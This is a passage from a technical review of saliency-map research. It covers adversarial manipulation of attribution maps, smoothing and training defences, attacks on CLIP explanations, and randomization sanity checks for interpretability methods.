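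Dombrowski and colleagues use the bound to motivate a defence they call β-smoothing. The ReLU network still makes the predictions, but the map comes from a copy of the network that uses softplus with β around 1. SmoothGrad has a similar effect. For a network with a single ReLU, they prove that averaging the gradient over a certain bell-shaped noise gives exactly the gradient of the softplus version. For deeper networks, they only observe that the maps look alike. In the max example, averaging over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each feature changes the gradients from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to about (0.53, 0.47) and (0.47, 0.53). β-smoothing needs only one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one for each of its 10 to 50 noisy copies of the input.

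Both defences recovered the original maps from images that had been altered to fool the unsmoothed method. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can instead alter the image to change the smoothed map. When Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on 100 images, the forged maps resembled their targets less, and the perturbations were about as visible as before or more so. Smoothing therefore makes forgery harder but does not rule it out. The comparison may overstate the benefit of β-smoothing, because most attacks on β-smoothed maps ran for 200 or 500 steps, while most attacks on ordinary maps ran for 1,500, though the step sizes also differed.

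A smoothed map also describes a different function from the one that makes the predictions. In the max example, softplus with β = 1 raises the output from 1.00 to about 1.69. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced ReLU with softplus in a trained ResNet-50. Its accuracy on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, fell from 77% to 10%, the level expected from guessing. β-smoothing doesn't use the softplus copy for predictions, so it doesn't reduce accuracy. But if the copy can't classify images, it is hard to see why its map should explain the original network.

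### Training steadier networks

Other defences reduce the curvature of the network itself. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) defines curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the size of the gradient. It gives each layer its own β, penalizes large values of β during training, and limits how much each layer can amplify its input. It also subtracts (log 2)/β from softplus so that an input of zero gives zero.

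For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this lowered the average curvature from 271 to 70. Adding a penalty on the gradient's size lowered it to 25, and accuracy stayed at about 77%. Gradients became roughly ten times steadier under random noise. Srinivas and colleagues tested attacks on the networks' predictions but not on their maps. Their theory limits how far any perturbation, including a deliberate one, can change the gradient, but the limit depends on the model's largest curvature anywhere. The reported 25 is only an average over test images, and an attacker would look for inputs where the curvature is higher.

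Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify deliberately altered images correctly, can be extended to the saliency map. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalize differences between the Grad-CAM maps of an image and its altered copy. They also penalize maps that stray from a reference region, because a stable map can still point to a misleading part of the image. They report 37% higher accuracy under attack than competing methods, with 16% more training time. However, they produce the altered copies by attacking the prediction, so the training does not directly prepare the network for attacks that change the map but not the prediction.

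Mehrpanah and colleagues found a measure that takes much less computation. They raised the learning rate, which is the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights. Training with large steps can't settle where the loss curves steeply, so it ends at weights around which the loss is flatter. Under several assumptions, they prove that the loss is then also flatter around the inputs.

The researchers attacked the maps of every trained network directly, so the defence did not depend on the attacker being unaware of it. They measured sensitivity as essentially the distance between the maps before and after the attack, with each map rescaled to length 1. For the gradient map of a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a higher learning rate cut the average distance from 0.61 to 0.10, which means the angle between the two maps fell from roughly 35 degrees to 6. Accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Penalizing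 the gradient's size gave a similar result, but training took about four times as long.

The attacks were fairly weak, using 10 steps where Ghorbani and colleagues used 300, so an attack with more steps might do better. The gains were also smaller for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the sensitivity of the gradient map fell only from 0.35 to 0.24 and that of integrated gradients rose slightly.

Maps based on attention often stayed the same or got worse. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute attention weights, which determine how much each patch draws on the others. Some saliency methods display these weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested five such methods on a standard vision transformer. With the higher learning rate, sensitivity stayed the same for one method and rose for the other four. For attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, sensitivity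 rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

They attribute this to softmax, the step that makes each patch's attention weights add up to 1. A higher learning rate concentrates attention on fewer patches, so an attacker can move more of it. Adversarial training made some of these maps steadier, but it kept attention almost uniform, and a uniform map doesn't show which patches matter.

### Vision-language models

Babadi and Karimipour (2026), in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, attacked saliency maps for CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. These maps show how closely CLIP's internal representation of each image patch matches its representation of a phrase. The attack slightly alters an image to shift the map towards an unrelated part of the scene while keeping the predicted label. In one example, the label stays "bench" but the map shifts to the background.

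They tested three CLIP models on three collections of photographs. The table gives the overlap between the top patches before and after the attack, as a range across the models. Overlap is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Photographs | Overlap of top patches |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 |

If both sets are the same size, an overlap of 0.45 means about 62% of the top patches stayed, and 0.87 means about 93% did. No predicted probability changed by more than 0.004. Perturbations designed for one CLIP model generally disturbed the others less.

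Babadi and Karimipour conclude that CLIP's explanations can be "arbitrarily manipulated", but these numbers don't support a claim that strong. Most of the top patches stayed in place, especially on Flickr30k. The small changes in probability are also weak evidence that the label stayed the same, because in a separate comparison on two images, some conventional attacks changed the label without moving any probability by more than 0.0014. When Babadi and Karimipour removed the part of their attack that targets the map, the overlap fell from 0.79 to 0.72, so it is unclear how much of the shift that part causes. The study does show that small perturbations can disturb maps that are not built from gradients.

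### Whether the network or the method is at fault

Ghorbani and colleagues do not blame the saliency methods. A gradient map shows how sensitive the network is at one input. The maps before and after a perturbation are both correct, and they differ because the network behaves differently at the two inputs. In the max example, the output at (1.00, 0.99) equals x₁ and is unaffected by small changes in x₂.

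In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that common robustness scores measure the network, although they are meant to compare saliency methods. They trained a good and a bad network on each of three datasets, including CIFAR-10, where the two reached 83.9% and 56.9% accuracy. One common score compares an image's map with the maps of nearby training images that the network puts in the same class. It ranked integrated gradients last among the methods on the good CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the bad one.

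Their alternative counts two images as similar only if the network also gives them similar scores for the predicted class. A second network generates images that are similar to the original in this sense, and the robustness score is the average distance between their maps and the original's. This score ranked the methods in the same order on the good and bad networks.

A constant order does not prove that the score measures only the method's effect. The score is a plain distance, and its definition does not include rescaling the maps, so a method that produces larger attributions would look less robust on any network. The requirement of similar outputs would not exclude the images that Dombrowski and colleagues altered to forge maps, because those images were close to the originals and received almost the same outputs. An average over generated images would probably miss such cases, because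 an attacker has to search for them.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that robustness and accuracy may conflict. SmoothGrad came second for robustness but last for fidelity, which measures how well attributions predict the drop in output when features are removed. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had low robustness but higher fidelity. Fidelity has the usual weakness of deletion tests, but the max example shows the same conflict. Smoothing gives each feature about half the importance at (1.00, 0.99), which is fair for the surrounding region but wrong at that exact point, where a slight increase in x₂ changes nothing.

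Whether the network or the gradient method is to blame therefore depends on what the map is for. If the map is meant to describe the network at one exact input, the gradient does so correctly, and the instability comes from the network. But a doctor choosing a biopsy site needs to know which tissue supports the diagnosis, and that should not depend on invisible noise in the scan. The gradient is the wrong method for that purpose, even when it is computed correctly.

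## Maps that survive the randomization of the model

Saliency maps can also fail by staying the same when the model changes. Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones and computed its guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random numbers, erasing everything it had learned, and computed the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

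### Two randomization tests

The first test is to randomize a trained network's weights and check whether its maps change. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layer, which produces the class scores, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the layer that receives the pixels, computing a new map after each step. In another version, they randomized one layer at a time and left the rest as trained. This shows which layers a map depends on.

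The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a handwritten 3 might carry the label 7, and trains a new network until it reproduces more than 95% of them. A network can only do this by memorizing individual images, and on new images it does no better than guessing. A method that gives this network the same maps as one trained on the correct labels cannot be explaining how images relate to their labels.

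"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that it randomized in 17 steps, and on two smaller networks trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The label test used only the smaller networks. Besides rank correlation and SSIM, the paper compared maps using a measure based on the directions of edges.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the weight test on every network and dataset: their maps did not change however much of the network was random. In the label test, the guided backpropagation maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a viewer could easily mistake them for a sensible explanation. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear than the gradient's, because on Inception v3 its maps changed about as little, as measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that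 failed.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool, marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network and no training data, so it would fail both tests. Yet its output for three ImageNet photographs closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias. An edge detector will outline the bird in a photograph, and a viewer who expects the bird to matter may accept the outline as an explanation.

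Part of the resemblance comes from the network's architecture. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Each pixel away from the border lies under the filter at nine positions. Its gradient is the sum of the filter weights that fall on it at the positions where the ReLU is on. In an evenly lit area, all nine ReLUs are on or all are off, so every pixel has the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradients differ. The edges therefore appear in the map even if the nine weights are random.

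### Same outline, scrambled signs

Integrated gradients and gradient times input produced Inception v3 maps in which a bird's shape was still recognizable after several steps of randomization. The rank correlation between the original and randomized maps stayed high for absolute scores, but for signed scores it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

A linear model with six pixels shows how both can happen. The image is x = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0), where 0 is black.

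| | Weights | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (0.5, −0.2, 0.3, 2, −1, 0.4) | (0, 0, 0, 2, −1, 0) |
| Random | (−1, 0.8, 0.1, −1.5, 0.7, −0.3) | (0, 0, 0, −1.5, 0.7, 0) |

Both maps rank the fourth pixel first, the fifth second and the black pixels tied for last by absolute value, so the rank correlation is 1. When the signs are kept, the two rankings are reversed and the correlation is −1. A heatmap of absolute scores would show the same two bright pixels for both models, even though the fourth pixel is evidence for the class in one model and against it in the other.

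Multiplying by the input causes the resemblance by copying the image's pattern into the map. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) also reports this effect and adds that conclusions from images do not carry over directly to text.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, argue that integrated gradients appears insensitive to randomization because of how researchers measured it. They were replying to a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which compared only the absolute values of the scores. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all those pixels a score of zero for any network, and these shared zeros raise the correlation between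 maps. In a six-pixel example with two white pixels, the rank correlation of the absolute scores would still be 0.92 even if random weights swapped the ranks of the white pixels.

When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the pixels that differed from the baseline, the average correlation over 50 images dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was random. Two random vectors, each multiplied by the same image, also correlate at about 0.42, so the remaining similarity comes from the image. When they included signs and all pixels, the correlation fell to zero.

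*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* later reported the signed correlation too, so the two groups largely agree on the numbers. Integrated gradients does depend on the weights. But shared zeros can't explain the high absolute correlation on ImageNet photographs, because few of their pixels match the baseline exactly. Many heatmaps also don't show whether a score is positive or negative. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately, and acknowledge that researchers need to study how viewers interpret such pictures.

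*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) changes the maps instead. It compares the gradients of all the class scores, not just the chosen one, then treats some pixels as irrelevant and sets their scores to zero. With this change, gradient times input and LRP pass the tests.

### Images with only one object

An MNIST image contains one digit on an empty background. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and so might a correct map for a random network, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that similar maps are therefore weak evidence about the method. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show one centred object, may have the same problem.

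They designed tasks in which a correct map would highlight only part of the image's content. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST images, then trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize which shape, if any, had been added. In another, they combined two small photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks, and its maps for random networks looked clearly different. The plain gradient did equally well.

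Yona and Greenfeld show example maps without similarity scores, but these are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't fully explain the original failures. Having only one object in the image explains why two maps cover the same digit, but not why the bone X-ray maps are nearly identical. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass on suitable tasks, the tests give no reason to prefer one over the other.

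### Noise and partly random networks

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) agree that a map should respond to the weights, but they object to ranking saliency methods by how much their maps change when the weights are randomized.

One reason is that noisy maps do well under SSIM. Two unrelated noise maps score close to zero because their light and dark areas don't vary together. Binder and colleagues prove that two maps can't be expected to score lower than unrelated ones unless they tend to vary in opposite directions. A method that returned fresh noise for every network would therefore get the best result while explaining nothing. Gradient maps of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage. The bias toward noise may be why Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, did poorly under SSIM.

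Another reason is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's response intact. If the trained lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the output can't depend on the grass whatever the layers above do, so a correct map leaves it blank both before and after the randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons has activations ten times as large as those in another group of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if the first group's total contribution under random weights is positive, the second group's contribution has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it.

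Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained correlated with the original ones, and the LRP map barely changed. This was the correct result, because the network's behaviour had also changed little.

This objection is strong for the early steps of the cascade. It is much weaker for the last step, where guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even though no trained layer remained.

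Binder and colleagues also found that deletion tests rank the methods in the opposite order from randomization tests. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred versions and measured how far the prediction fell. It fell further with guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP than with the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

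Zimmermann and Loho (2026) report similar results in *Hidden Monotonicity*. On a ResNet18, guided backpropagation placed 62% of its total score inside the object's outline, compared with 53% for integrated gradients and 43% for a random map. Removing the pixels it identified also lowered the class score faster.

These results show that guided backpropagation often highlights pixels that matter, but they don't show that it finds them by using what the network has learned. In photographs of a single object, a method might do well because it traces the object's edges, which would also explain why it failed the randomization test. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to decide whether randomization affects a method's maps at all.

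### Revised versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) revised the weight test in two ways. Its smooth version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and it randomizes the network from the bottom up. These changes made the gradient-based methods look considerably worse, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies, and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of that gap, or averaging over 50 copies does not remove enough of the noise.

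The efficient version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into a histogram, computes the histogram's entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i, and measures the relative rise after full randomization:

(ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

If a trained network's map has 90% of its pixels in one bin of the histogram and 10% in another, the entropy is 0.33. If the random network's map has half in each, the entropy is 0.69, and the result, the relative increase in entropy, is about 1.1. The idea is that a random network should get a less orderly map. However, the histogram doesn't record where the pixels are. If randomization moved all the importance from a dog to the sky but left the spread of scores unchanged, the result would be zero.

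The efficient version ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. Hedström and colleagues also measured how reliably each version responded to small and large disturbances. In all 16 combinations of dataset, network and set of methods, at least one revised version scored higher than the original, though often only slightly, and no version scored above 0.74 out of 1. Every saliency method they tested changed to some degree under randomization, so all of them passed the test if any measurable change counts as a pass, which is a very weak requirement.

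### The test in recent work

Researchers still use the test to evaluate new methods. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of classifiers for remote-sensing images, uses the efficient version. Sarpong and Commey list both original tests in their checklist as necessary but not sufficient.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026), which describes a vision transformer with a built-in saliency map, shows how much the result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was 0.963, which suggests that they barely differed. But the rank correlation was negative, and the overlap between the two maps' top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

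Cosine similarity is high for any two maps whose scores are all positive and nearly equal. For instance, the maps (1, 1.2, 1, 0.8) and (1, 0.8, 1, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.96 and a rank correlation of −1.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations that produce the maps. It treats the backward pass as a set of weighted paths from the output to the pixels and measures the distance between the path distributions of two networks. In the cascading test, this distance separated trained from randomized networks even where their maps looked alike. A method can therefore use the weights during the backward pass and still lose most of the difference between the networks by the time it reaches the pixels. Measuring this distance helps researchers studying the method, but not users who see only the map.

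### Random networks as a control for other tools

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that tools for explaining neural networks produce false findings like those of a 2009 brain-scanning study. In that study, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. They had run so many statistical comparisons without correcting for their number that some were bound to look significant. The paper cites reports of plausible explanations for random networks from saliency methods, from sparse autoencoders, which look for interpretable features in a network's activations, and from searches for the circuits that carry out a task.

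The paper proposes applying the same tool to many randomized copies of the network. If B random networks are tested and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applies this to probes, simple models trained to predict some property of the input from a network's internal activations. Researchers often take a probe's high accuracy as a sign that the network represents the property. Probes on every layer of BERT, a language model, predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random networks.

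Another experiment used probes on the language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. A probe on the word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and the final trained layers clearly outperformed the random control. The trained layers therefore added information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. As with gradient times input, much of what the probes appeared to find in the model was already in the input.

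For saliency maps, the paper suggests scoring how well the attributions correlate with the effects of changing the input. That score would not suit this test. In a linear model, gradient times input exactly predicts the effect of setting each feature to zero, whether the weights are trained or random. Every random model would score as high as the trained one, so p would be 1 and the map would fail the test even though it was exactly right.
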